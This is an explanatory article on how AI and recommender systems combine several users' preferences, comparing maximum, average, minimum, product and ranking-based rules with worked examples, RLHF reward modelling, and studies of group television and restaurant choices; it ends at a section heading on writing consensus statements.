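# Combining the preferences of several users in one AI system: maximum, average and other rules

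## Combining several users' scores: the problem and the main rules

Preference aggregation is the task of turning the preferences of several people into one decision. Its mathematical study, social choice theory, goes back to Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, two eighteenth-century Frenchmen who disagreed about how an election should work. The same task arises when one AI system serves people who want different things. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, gives everyday examples such as annotators who disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better, a recommender system with millions of users, and an assistant that helps a family plan a holiday. The assistant has to choose one plan even if the family members disagree, because they will take the holiday together.

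In its simplest form, the problem involves $n$ users and a set of options, such as holiday plans, films or possible answers to a question. Each user $i$ has a score $u_i(x)$ for each option $x$, a number for how much the user likes that option. The user may have stated the score, or a model may have predicted it from the user's earlier behaviour. An aggregation rule turns all these scores into one choice. Economists call the scores utilities and a formula that combines them a social welfare function.

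A minority, in what follows, means the users whose preferences differ from those of most users served, whatever demographic group they belong to.

### Four rules and one family

Four rules come up again and again, under several names each:

- The maximum rule rates an option by its highest individual score, $\max_i u_i(x)$, and chooses the option with the best rating. Researchers on group recommendation call it "most pleasure".
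- The average rule rates an option by the mean score, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i(x)$. Other names are utilitarian and additive.
- The minimum rule rates an option by its lowest individual score, $\min_i u_i(x)$. Other names are egalitarian, least misery and max-min, the last because the rule maximises the minimum. Despite the similar name, max-min is the opposite of the maximum rule.
- The product rule multiplies the scores together, $\prod_i u_i(x)$. Other names are multiplicative and Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash.

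Suppose ten users must share one of three options, P, Q and R. Seven of them like P and three dislike it. Everyone finds Q fairly good. One of the three who dislike P loves R, and the other nine users strongly dislike it.

| Option | Seven users | Two users | One user |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Q | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The maximum rule picks R because one user gave it a 10. The average rule picks P, which averages 6.2, compared with 6.0 for Q and 1.9 for R. The minimum rule picks Q, whose lowest score is 6, compared with 2 for P and 1 for R. The product rule also picks Q, whose scores multiply to about 60 million, compared with 17 million for P and 10 for R.

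The average favours P and the product favours Q, because the average depends on the differences between scores and the product depends on their ratios. Moving from Q to P raises seven users' scores by 2 points each, 14 in all, and lowers three users' scores by 4 points each, 12 in all, so the average rises slightly. If six users gained and four lost by the same amounts, the average would fall even though most users preferred P, so the average rule is not just a majority vote. The seven gains multiply the product by $(8/6)^7$, or about 7.5, while the three losses divide it by $3^3 = 27$, so the product falls.

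All four rules belong to a single family. For positive scores and a number $p$, the power mean of an option is

$$M_p(x) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(x)^p\right)^{1/p} \quad (p \neq 0), \qquad M_0(x) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} u_i(x)\right)^{1/n}.$$

*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) uses this family to infer, from a policy maker's past decisions, which rule they were implicitly following. At $p = 1$ the formula is the ordinary average. At $p = 0$ it is the geometric mean, which ranks options exactly as the product does. It approaches the maximum as $p$ goes to infinity and the minimum as $p$ goes to minus infinity.

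As $p \to \infty$, $M_p$ approaches the highest score, $u_{\max}$. Factoring $u_{\max}$ out of the bracket leaves the mean of the terms $(u_i/u_{\max})^p$. Each term is at most 1 and at least one equals 1, so the mean lies between $1/n$ and 1, and its $1/p$ power approaches 1 as $p$ grows. The same argument applied to the reciprocals of the scores shows that $M_p$ approaches the minimum as $p \to -\infty$. As $p \to 0$, the logarithm of $M_p$ approaches the average of the logarithms of the scores, so $M_p$ approaches the geometric mean.

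Pardeshi and colleagues prove that $M_p$ never falls as $p$ rises. Each option's rating therefore rises from its lowest score to its highest, unless everyone gives it the same score, as with Q, in which case its rating stays the same.

| $p$ | P | Q | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\infty$ (minimum) | 2 | 6 | 1 | Q |
| $-1$ | 4.2 | 6 | 1.1 | Q |
| $0$ (product) | 5.3 | 6 | 1.3 | Q |
| $1$ (average) | 6.2 | 6 | 1.9 | P |
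| $2$ | 6.8 | 6 | 3.3 | P |
| $10$ | 7.7 | 6 | 7.9 | R |
| $\infty$ (maximum) | 8 | 6 | 10 | R |

As $p$ rises, the winner changes from Q to P where $0.7 \cdot 8^p + 0.3 \cdot 2^p = 6^p$, at about $p = 0.75$. It changes from P to R at about $p = 8.7$, where one score of 10, raised to the power $p$, outweighs seven scores of 8 raised to the same power. The average rule, at $p = 1$, is therefore close to the range where the compromise Q wins, while the maximum rule, which is the limit as $p$ goes to infinity, is far from it.

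When the exponent $p$ is below 1, equal scores give a higher rating than unequal ones with the same total, and when $p$ is above 1 they give a lower one. Suppose two users' scores change from 8 and 2 to 7 and 3. With $p = 1$ the rating depends only on the average, which stays the same. With $p = 0.5$ the rule adds up square roots, so the first user's term falls by 0.18, the second's rises by 0.32, and the rating goes up. With $p = 2$ it adds up squares, so the first term falls by 15, the second rises by only 5, and the rating goes down.

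In economics, the Pigou-Dalton principle requires that such an equalising transfer never lower the collective rating. *Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities* (2018) reports that the power means with $p$ no greater than 1 are the only functions that satisfy a short list of axioms, including this principle and equal treatment of all individuals. It credits the family of functions to the economist Anthony Atkinson. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical monograph, notes that writers on welfare economics often exclude values of $p$ greater than 1. For those values, redistribution from richer to poorer always lowers the collective rating, and when $p$ is infinite, a society's welfare depends only on that of "its most privileged citizen".

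Exponents above 1 are appropriate when the numbers measure harm and the aim is to make the total small. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) uses them for this case, where a high $p$ gives most weight to the person who suffers most. If the numbers measure liking instead, the same formula gives most weight to the best-off user.

### One keen user is not a minority

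The maximum rule can override a large majority and still leave most of the minority worse off, as the ten users show. The three users in the minority get 2 points each from P. The maximum rule replaces P with R, which raises one of them to 10 but lowers the other two to 1 and the seven in the majority from 8 to 1. Q would have raised all three minority users to 6.

The maximum rule does not generally favour small groups either. If R is not available, the rule chooses P over Q, because 8 is more than 6, and the majority gets its favourite at the minority's expense. The result depends only on the highest score, which may come from someone in the minority or the majority. An option R′ that scored 10 for the user who loves R and 9 for the other nine would therefore be rated only as good as R. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, calls the rule "elitist" and points out that an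 option can be best by this rule even when another would be better for some members of the group and worse for none.

Endriss also says that the maximum is the right rule when all that matters is that at least one participant reaches their goal. For example, ten people searching for the same lost document need only one good lead between them. The maximum does not suit a family on holiday, because each member's enjoyment matters.

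The minimum rule has a milder version of the same defect, because it too depends on a single score. An option that gives nine users 10 and one user 5.9 loses to Q, although nine users would gain 4 points each and the tenth would lose only 0.1. The product and average rules both choose that option over Q. The minimum rule also cannot rank options whose lowest scores are equal. The usual fix, which economists call leximin, is to compare the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on. The minimum rule protects whichever user is worst off. This often helps a minority, but a single hard-to-please user can hold back a minority as easily as a majority.

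### Rules that use only rankings

Often nobody has scores, only rankings or choices between pairs. Several rules need nothing more.

The Borda count gives an option one point for every option that a user ranks below it, and adds up the points over all users. Dividing this total by the number of comparisons gives the Borda score, which is the share of comparisons that an option wins against a randomly drawn alternative, over all users. The Copeland rule ranks options by how many other options they beat in two-way majority contests. An option that beats every other one is a Condorcet winner.

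All of these rules pick P for the ten users. P beats Q by seven votes to three and R by nine to one, so it is the Condorcet winner. Its Borda score is 16 out of 20, or 0.8, against 0.6 for Q and 0.1 for R. If the seven users scored P 6.1 instead of 8, these rules would still pick it by the same margins, because the rankings would be the same, but the average rule would switch to Q. The rankings show that seven users prefer P to Q, but not how strongly.

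The ranking rules also disagree among themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an election with 21 voters and four candidates, A to D:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

C is the Condorcet winner, though it beats B by only 11 votes to 10. B has the higher Borda count, 44 to 38, largely because every voter ranks B above D. Both sides of the eighteenth-century dispute still have defenders. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known methods produce three different winners.

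There may also be no Condorcet winner. If one voter ranks the options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each option therefore loses to one of the others in a majority vote.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem, now called Arrow's theorem, that generalises this difficulty. It applies to every procedure that turns any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking without circles. No such procedure can at once follow every unanimous preference, rank any two options using only people's rankings of those two, and avoid making one person a dictator whose preferences always prevail.

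Most voting rules give up the second condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) shows how the Borda count breaks it. Two voters rank four options in the order B, A, C, D, a third ranks them A, B, C, D, and B wins. If the third voter moves B to the bottom, A wins, although no voter has changed their mind about A versus B.

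### Why scores need a common scale

Numerical scores carry more information than rankings, but they remove Arrow's problem only if one person's numbers can be compared with another's. Arrow thought that adding up different people's utilities made no sense. The economist Amartya Sen later proved that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when every user supplies precise numbers, if those numbers can't be compared between users.

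Different rules require different kinds of comparison between users. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* separates comparisons of level (is Ann better off under this option than Bob is under that one?) from comparisons of units (is Ann's gain twice as large as Bob's loss?). The minimum and maximum rules require comparisons of level, because each judges an option by one person's score, the lowest or the highest. The average rule requires comparisons of units. Adding a constant to all of one user's scores raises every option's average equally and leaves the winner the same, but multiplying those scores by a constant can change the winner.

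Two small changes to the ten users' scores show how much hangs on this.

Suppose one of the two users in the middle column answers on a scale twice as long, so that their scores for P, Q and R become 4, 12 and 2. Their preferences have not changed. But the maximum rule now picks Q instead of R, because 12 is the highest score in the table, and the average rule picks Q instead of P, because Q averages 6.6 and P averages 6.4.

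Without that change, if one of the seven answers on a scale from 0 to 1, their scores of 8, 6 and 1 become 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. The lowest score for Q falls to 0.6 and the lowest for P to 0.8, so the minimum rule selects P instead of Q.

Neither change affects how the product rule ranks the options. If a user multiplies every score by the same positive constant, every option's product is multiplied by that constant, so the order stays the same. Endriss reports that, under mild conditions, the product is the only reasonable rule with this property, much as the sum is the only one unaffected by where each user sets their zero point.

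The drawback of this immunity is that the product depends heavily on where zero is. If the three users who dislike P add 5 points to every score they give, the gaps between their scores stay the same and the average rule still picks P. But the product rule switches from Q to P, because a drop from 11 to 7 is proportionally much smaller than a drop from 6 to 2. A score of exactly zero from one user makes an option's product zero, however highly the others score it. Negative scores make the rule meaningless, since two of them multiply to a positive number.

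One common remedy is to normalise each user's scores by rescaling them so that the favourite option gets 1 and the least liked gets 0. This puts everyone on the same footing in one sense, but it changes the results. For the ten users, the normalised averages are 0.75 for Q and 0.74 for P, so the average rule now picks Q. The maximum rule produces a three-way tie, because each option is somebody's favourite and therefore scores 1. The average rule's choice now also depends on options that lose. If R is removed and the scores are normalised again, every user gives 1 to one of the two remaining options and 0 to the other, so the average rule becomes a majority vote, which P wins by seven to three.

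Normalisation also faces a moral objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a person who is content with cheap food and a person whom only caviar satisfies. Normalisation treats the two as equally well off when each has their favourite food, which is not obviously fair to the person with modest tastes. Asking users for words such as "good" and "poor" instead of numbers does not avoid the difficulty, since some people grade more harshly than others. These problems arise even if no one exaggerates their scores to win.

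Whichever normalisation a designer picks, the choice decides part of the outcome. The product rule doesn't require the designer to choose a unit for each user's scores, but its result depends on where each user's zero point is set. The average, whose best-known defence is Harsanyi's theorem, depends on the units but not on the zero points.

### How a language model learns from many people's choices

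A company that trains a chatbot on human judgments usually has a large set of choices between pairs of answers, rather than a table of scores like the one above. The standard way to use these choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Conitzer and colleagues describe as the main method leading AI companies used to make their language models more capable and controllable. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps.

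The developer first collects comparisons by having a language model write two answers to a prompt $x$ and asking an annotator which one is better. Each annotator sees only a small part of the prompts and answers, so the data are sparse.

Next, the developer needs an assumption that links choices to scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It takes the chance that a user with scores $u$ prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ to be a logistic function of the difference in score:

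$$\Pr(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta\,(u(y) - u(y'))}}.$$

The choice sharpness $\eta$ measures how reliably the user picks the higher-scoring answer. With $\eta = 1$, the user picks an answer with a one-point lead 73 per cent of the time and one with a two-point lead 88 per cent. With $\eta = 3$, the user picks an answer with a one-point lead 95 per cent of the time.

The formula depends only on the product of $\eta$ and the score difference, so the choices of a careful user with mild preferences may look exactly like those of a careless user with strong ones. Adding a constant to all of a user's scores also leaves the probabilities unchanged. Comparisons therefore don't determine a common unit or a zero point, and every rule in the power-mean family needs at least one of the two.

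The third step is to fit a reward model, a neural network $r(x, y)$ that gives every answer a score. The developer sets $\eta$ to 1 and adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. For each comparison, with $y^+$ the answer the annotator preferred and $y^-$ the other, the training loss is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-))}\right).$$

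This loss is about 0.13 when the network scores the preferred answer two points higher than the other, and about 2.13 when it scores it two points lower. Training adjusts the network most for the pairs it gets wrong. Once trained, the reward model can score answers that no annotator has seen.

Last, the developer trains the language model itself against these scores. In this setting researchers call the language model a policy, written $\pi$, and think of it as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. Training looks for the policy with the highest value of

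$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right).$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers that the policy produces. The second is the KL penalty, in which the Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the policy has moved from $\pi_{\text{base}}$, the model before this stage of training, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Without the penalty, it would put all its probability on whichever answer has the top score.

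A smaller weight $\lambda$ makes the policy more sensitive to differences in reward. If two answers start out equally likely and the reward model scores one a point higher, that answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other with $\lambda = 1$, and about 148 times as likely with $\lambda = 0.2$. As Halpern and colleagues point out, an aggregation error that looks minor in the reward model can therefore become large in the finished policy.

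The usual procedure pools all annotators' comparisons and fits one reward model to them, as though there were a single set of true scores and every disagreement were noise. Nobody chooses an aggregation rule at any step. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give a small example of what pooling can lose. Half the population scores three answers A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half scores them at 0, ½ and 1. In the pooled data every pair splits fifty-fifty, so there is no basis for ranking the answers, and chance variation in the sample may lead the reward model to favour A or C, which half the people score at 0. If the developer records which group made each comparison and fits two sets of scores, the minimum rule and the product rule both pick B. The average rule still can't separate the answers, since all three average ½.

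## Choosing television for three viewers: ten rules on one table of ratings

Software that chooses for groups predates today's AI chatbots, and its designers had to pick an aggregation rule by hand. The computer scientist Judith Masthoff counted three main systems of this kind in *Group modeling* (2004), each with a different rule.

PolyLens extended MovieLens, a service that recommends films to individuals, so that a group could ask for a film together. It used the minimum rule because its designers assumed that people go to see films in small groups, and that a small group is as happy as its least happy member.

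INTRIGUE recommended sights to groups of tourists. It used a weighted average in which a subgroup's weight depended on its size and its "relevance", which was higher for children and disabled visitors. A minority could therefore have more influence than its size alone would give it, but only if the designers had considered that minority in advance.

MusicFX chose the radio station in a company's fitness centre. Members scored every station from −2 to +2. The system added 2 to each score, squared the result and averaged over the people exercising at the time. Squaring corresponds to the exponent $p = 2$ in the power-mean family, so it favours stations that divide people. A station that one person loves (+2) and another feels neutral about (0) gets 16 + 4 = 20 points, while a station that both quite like (+1) gets 9 + 9 = 18. The system reduced this effect by leaving out stations that someone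 present scored below a floor and by making a weighted random pick from the top few, which also kept the same station from playing all day.

Nobody had measured how well these rules worked or what a different rule would have changed, so Masthoff ran ten rules on one small table of ratings. She had in mind a television that puts together a programme, such as a personal news broadcast, from short clips for whoever is watching.

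### The table and its winners

Three imaginary viewers score ten clips from 1 (really hate) to 10 (really like). The last four columns show what the main rules compare.

| Clip | John | Adam | Mary | Highest | Lowest | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 | 100 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 18 | 180 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 13 | 48 |
| D | 6 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 22 | 378 |
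| E | 10 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 26 | 630 |
| F | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 26 | 648 |
| G | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 17 | 180 |
| H | 8 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 23 | 432 |
| I | 10 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 20 | 210 |
| J | 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 22 | 384 |

Under the maximum rule, A, E and I tie at 10. Under the average rule, E and F tie with totals of 26 points. The minimum rule picks F, because nobody gives it less than 8, and the product rule also picks F, by 648 to 630. The Copeland rule picks E, which beats eight of the other nine clips in majority contests. E draws with A because John scores the two equally, Adam prefers E and Mary prefers A.

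Going from E to F is an equalising transfer, because scores of 10, 9 and 7 become 9, 9 and 8. F therefore wins for every exponent $p$ below 1, and E wins just above 1. A overtakes E at about $p = 3.4$, beyond which Mary's gain from 9 to 10 outweighs Adam's loss from 7 to 1. Under the maximum rule, which counts only each programme's highest score, A, E and I tie at 10.

Masthoff included clip A to see how much weight people put on avoiding misery. John and Mary love it and Adam hates it. Besides the rules above and the Borda count, she considered five others:

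- Plurality: each viewer votes for their favourite, and the clip with the most votes wins. In Masthoff's version a viewer with several equal favourites votes for all of them.
- Approval voting: each viewer votes for every clip they score above a threshold.
- Average with a floor, which Masthoff calls "average without misery": the rule drops every clip that some viewer scores below a threshold and ranks the others by their average.
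- Turn-taking, or the "fairness strategy": the viewers choose one after another, and each uses the others' scores to decide between equal favourites.
- Most respected person: the ranking follows one viewer's scores, and the others' scores only break ties.

| Rule | First choice | Place of clip A |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | A, E or I | joint first |
| Plurality | A | first |
| Copeland | E | second |
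| Borda count | F | third |
| Turn-taking | depends on who starts | in the first three |
| Average | E or F | sixth |
| Approval (above 5) | D, E, F, H or J | joint sixth |
| Product | F | ninth |
| Minimum | F | last |
| Average with a floor of 4 | E or F | excluded |
| Most respected person (Adam) | F | last |

The table has eleven rows because Masthoff counts the average and the product as two versions of one strategy.

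Plurality and Copeland rank A highly because two of the three viewers like it best or equal best. The maximum rule would rank it highly even if only Mary liked it. Under turn-taking, if John starts, he chooses E from his three 10s because it suits the others best, then Adam chooses F and Mary chooses A. Adam hates A, but he has just watched F, which he scored 9.

Masthoff uses a similar case to reject the principle that a Condorcet winner should always come first. Two of the three viewers prefer a clip with scores of 10, 1 and 10 to a clip that everyone scores 9, so the first clip wins, but it makes the other viewer miserable. She instead proposes requiring that each viewer's satisfaction with the whole programme stay above some threshold.

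### Thirty-nine students choose for the group

In the first experiment, Masthoff gave the table to 39 final-year computing students. She asked which clips the three viewers should watch if they had time for only one, then for two, and so on up to seven. She told 21 of the students that Adam was an 81-year-old grandfather, to see whether they would give him extra consideration because of his age, but it made no significant difference.

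Seven students followed the average rule exactly, and their papers tended to have sums on them. Five followed the minimum rule exactly, and five followed the average with a floor. Six more followed the minimum rule for six clips but not for the seventh, where it requires B, a clip that only Adam likes. Three of them chose A instead and three chose I. One student wrote that Adam "will just have to put up with it". Two other students used some form of turn-taking. Nobody followed plurality or Copeland, and nobody followed the Borda count all the way.

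These counts depend on very few choices. The average rule and the minimum rule both allow a list that begins F, E, H, D, J, so only the sixth and seventh clips distinguish them. A student whose list matches a rule may have chosen it for another reason. Copeland requires 45 pairwise contests for ten clips, which is a lot to do by hand in a lecture room, so its absence is weak evidence about whether people would like its results.

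It is clearer what the students avoided. Almost all started with F, although A and E are the only clips that no other clip beats in a majority contest. Even several students whose lists fitted no rule left out both A and I.

Ten students went further and broke the Pareto rule, which says that an option should rank higher if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. Eight of them chose G before D. John scores both clips 6, but Adam and Mary both prefer D. Adam gives D 9 and G 6, and Mary gives D 7 and G 5. No rule in the power-mean family would rank G above D. Two of the students explained that they had looked at the disparities between the scores, and Masthoff concluded that the students must have valued fairness above pleasure. If so, they wanted more than protection for the worst-off viewer, because the minimum rule also ranks D above G.

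### Twenty-two judges and the sixth clip

People may choose by one rule and be happier with the results of another, so in a second experiment Masthoff asked 22 members of the university's academic staff to imagine watching clips with two friends. The participants took John's scores as their own, and the friends had Adam's and Mary's. Each participant read three programmes and estimated how satisfied each of the three viewers would be, on a scale from 1 to 7. Seven or eight people judged each programme.

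The totals below add up each viewer's scores for the six clips in five of the programmes.

| Rule | Programme | John | Adam | Mary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | A E I B D F | 49 | 38 | 46 |
| Average | E F H D J A | 51 | 43 | 46 |
| Product | F E H J D I | 51 | 45 | 43 |
| Average with a floor | E F H D J B | 45 | 51 | 41 |
| Minimum | F E H J D G | 47 | 48 | 41 |

On average, the judges thought no viewer would be dissatisfied with the programme from the maximum rule, the average rule, the product rule, the average with a floor or the Borda count. The product rule's programme was the only one that every judge rated at least 4 out of 7 for every viewer, and its average rating was above 5 for each viewer. Masthoff called the product rule the most promising and dropped the minimum rule, Copeland and plurality from the list of rules to investigate further.

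The evidence for that ranking is weaker than it looks. Every rule in the table except the maximum rule chose D, E, F, H and J in some order, and these rules differ only in their sixth clip. The product rule added I, the average rule A, the average with a floor B, and the minimum rule G. The product rule's success therefore depends on seven or eight people's opinion of one clip among six.

The minimum rule fails because it prefers G, whose lowest score is 5, to B, whose lowest score is 4. Mary scores both at 5, yet the judges expected her to be significantly less satisfied with the programme that contained G. Masthoff suggests that B at least pleases Adam, while G pleases nobody, so Mary is more annoyed that her favourite, A, is missing.

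The maximum rule's good result is more surprising, since the rule can start with a clip Adam hates. It does better over six clips than over one because the highest scores come from different viewers. It first picks the three clips that John or Mary rated 10, then moves to the clips whose highest score is 9, all of which Adam rated 9. The six clips therefore include all three of John's favourites, Mary's only favourite and three of Adam's four. Almost all the judges mentioned whether viewers saw their favourite clips, which mattered more to the judges than Masthoff had expected.

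Masthoff and Gatt, in *In Pursuit of Satisfaction and the Prevention of Embarrassment* (2006), put this kind of compensation into a formula. A viewer's satisfaction after a new clip $i$ is

$$S_{\text{new}} = \delta\, S_{\text{old}} + \text{impact}(i),$$

where $\delta$, between 0 and 1, says how much of the earlier feeling remains. To find the impact they adjust the score for how generously the viewer scores in general, subtract the midpoint of the scale, 5.5, and square the result, keeping the minus sign if there is one. Squaring reflects a finding from the 2004 experiment, that the judges treated the step from 9 to 10 as larger than a step in the middle of the scale.

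Without the adjustment for generosity, a clip Adam scores 9 has an impact of $3.5^2 = 12.25$, and clip A has an impact of $-4.5^2 = -20.25$. If nothing fades ($\delta = 1$), Adam's satisfaction is −24.25 after A, E and I. The three clips he scores 9 then raise it to −12, 0.25 and 12.5. He is unhappy for the first four of the six clips and mildly content at the end. Masthoff and Gatt found that values of $\delta$ from 0.8 to 1 agreed best with the 2004 judgments, so the judges apparently assumed that viewers carry most of their earlier satisfaction forward.

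A group that chooses one film has no later clip to make up for the first, and neither does a family that chooses one holiday. Even a long programme helps Adam only if his turn comes. Had John and Mary between them given six clips a 10, the maximum rule could have filled the whole programme without a single one of his favourites. (A menu from which each person takes only the item they want is a different case, because nobody has to sit through the rest.)

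Masthoff acknowledges the limits of both experiments. They used one table of ratings for three hypothetical viewers, and the judges guessed at other people's satisfaction without watching anything. Nearly all the participants studied or worked at a university. She also assumed that the scores were accurate and stayed the same, but a third experiment, with 34 students, suggested that scores can change. Students who imagined first seeing news of a deadly fire in their own university building lost interest in everything else on the programme, and their average score for an item about an earthquake fell from 5.5 to 4.0. A system that chooses clips in sequence may therefore have to recalculate the scores after each one.

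### What real households watch

Television ratings companies record who is in the room, so researchers can check which rule best predicts what groups watch. In *Evaluation of Group Profiling Strategies* (2011), Senot, Kostadinov and colleagues compared real groups' interests with predictions that combined the members' individual profiles in several ways, to find out which factors should decide the choice of rule. However, groups that watch together often enough to study are hard to find. A 2010 study by Senot's team could use only 136 of the about 6,400 households in a British panel.

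Chaney, Gartrell and colleagues ran a much larger test in *A Large-scale Exploration of Group Viewing Patterns* (2014). They took a month of viewing records from Nielsen's panel of American households and kept the cases in which someone watched at least half of a programme, which left about 1.1 million viewings by 50,200 people. In about 280,000 cases at least two members of a household watched the same broadcast.

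The researchers first trained a model on what each person watched alone, to predict that person's interest in any programme. They then combined the predictions for each group's members by the maximum, average or minimum rule and checked which rule best matched what the group watched. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a method ranks a programme the group watched above one the group did not watch. Random guessing scores 50 per cent.

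| Rule | AUC |
|---|---|
| Maximum | 83.0% |
| Average | 82.6% |
| Minimum | 79.7% |

The maximum rule was slightly ahead of the average for every type of group, and the minimum rule was last. One member's enthusiasm therefore predicted joint viewing better than the absence of objections did. But the gap between the maximum and the average was very small, and Chaney and colleagues found that neither fits well everywhere. Couples' actual viewing looked like a mixture of the two. When both partners disliked a programme, they were less likely to watch it than any of the three rules implied, and when both liked it a lot, they were slightly more likely to.

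The average did worst where one partner strongly wanted a programme and the other strongly did not. Chaney and colleagues suggest that couples may take turns getting their way. Each evening would then look like the maximum rule, while over a month both partners would get their share. The recordings can't confirm this. People may also influence each other's tastes, or choose to watch with those who already share them.

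Such data show what groups do, which is not necessarily what their members enjoy or consider fair. Someone who sits through half a football match because their partner wants it on counts as a viewer, while someone who leaves the room early doesn't. The minimum rule still came last, though it should, if anything, have benefited from the least happy members dropping out of the data.

The strength of the viewers' relationships may also matter. Gartrell and others proposed in 2010 that a recommender should use the maximum rule for groups with strong ties, the average for intermediate ones and the minimum for people who barely know each other. This is plausible because close friends may enjoy each other's pleasure and can expect their own turn later. But Barile, Draws and colleagues wrote in *Evaluating explainable social choice-based aggregation strategies for group recommendation* (2023) that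 the proposal rested on anecdotal observations of a few groups and that they knew of no study that had tested it.

### Which choices people call fair

Barile and colleagues studied which recommendations look fair to an outsider. In their first study, 399 people read about four friends who want to have dinner together and have scored three restaurants from 1 to 5.

| Restaurant | Alex | Anna | Sam | Leo |
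|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The maximum rule recommends C because of Alex's 5. The average rule recommends B, with 13 points to A's 12, and the minimum rule recommends A. The product rule, which was not in the study, produces a tie between A and B because each option's ratings multiply to 64. Each participant saw one rule's recommendation and said on a scale from −3 to 3 whether it was fair to everyone, whether the friends would agree on it and whether they would be satisfied.

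The maximum rule scored lowest on all three questions, well behind every other rule. It does side with the minority here, since Alex is the odd one out and gets his favourite, C, but the participants evidently did not regard this as protecting him. C has the lowest possible score for the other three, and A would have spared Alex his worst option while being much less bad for them.

The study also suggests that such judgments are noisy. Approval voting and the average rule both recommend restaurant B, yet of the two, participants rated only approval voting significantly less fair than the minimum rule. Tran and others (2019) used the same table in an earlier study and found the minimum rule among the worst. In that study each participant saw all the rules and rated the explanations that came with them, so small changes in method may reverse a result.

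In their second study, with 288 people, Barile and colleagues used groups of five friends and ten restaurants, and varied how the friends' tastes were distributed. The friends had already been to the rule's first three choices, so the rule recommended its fourth. This let the researchers include turn-taking, which makes sense only over several dinners.

| Type of group | Finding |
|---|---|
| All similar | Turn-taking and the maximum rule did best |
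| Two camps | Turn-taking and majority did best |
| All different | The average rule did best |
| One member against four | The maximum rule did worst |

The majority rule here recommends a restaurant that most of the friends like. The maximum rule's results contrast because one member's favourite will probably please the others if everyone has similar tastes, but if one member disagrees with the rest, the highest score may come from that member alone. The maximum rule can also produce many ties on a five-point scale. In the example that Barile and colleagues print for a like-minded group, five of the ten restaurants have a highest score of 5, so the rule leaves half the list tied.

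Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026), in *Consensus vs. Dissent*, repeated the design with 284 new participants and the same six rules, plus a language model that picked one of the rules for each group. Among the fixed rules, turn-taking had the highest average for fairness, at 0.61 on a scale from −3 to 3, followed by the average rule at 0.51 and the minimum rule at 0.48. The maximum and majority rules shared last place at 0.20. Individual answers varied so widely that these small differences could be chance, and across all groups the effect of the rule on fairness was not statistically significant. Matching the rule to the type of group did have a statistically significant effect. Language models that make the recommendation themselves seem to lean towards the average rule, since their choices often resembled that rule's in a test by Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent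 Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*.

A member who loses out might accept the result more readily if the system explained it. Barile and colleagues tested this in both their studies by adding a sentence such as "no group member has a real problem with it" to some recommendations, and found no effect on perceived fairness, agreement or satisfaction. However, their participants were outsiders whose own dinner did not depend on the recommendation.

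Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, tested whether people understand the rules. They showed 271 participants groups in which one member disagreed with the other four. Each participant practised with the average rule, the minimum rule or approval voting, then answered six questions about what the rule would do, getting 72 per cent right on average. Participants did better with the minimum rule than with approval voting, and felt that they understood the average rule better than approval voting. Neither a written explanation nor a bar chart helped. The hardest questions asked which change in the scores would have led to a different restaurant, which is what a member in the minority needs to work out to know how the group's choice could be changed. Participants got only about half of those questions right, with or without an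 explanation.

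## Writing statements a divided group can accept: predicted agreement for each person

Television viewers and diners choose from an existing list, but a group that disagrees about taxes or immigration may not have one, because nobody has yet written a statement that all its members could accept. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. One language model writes possible statements, and another predicts how much each member of the group would agree with them.

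### From written opinions to a ranked list

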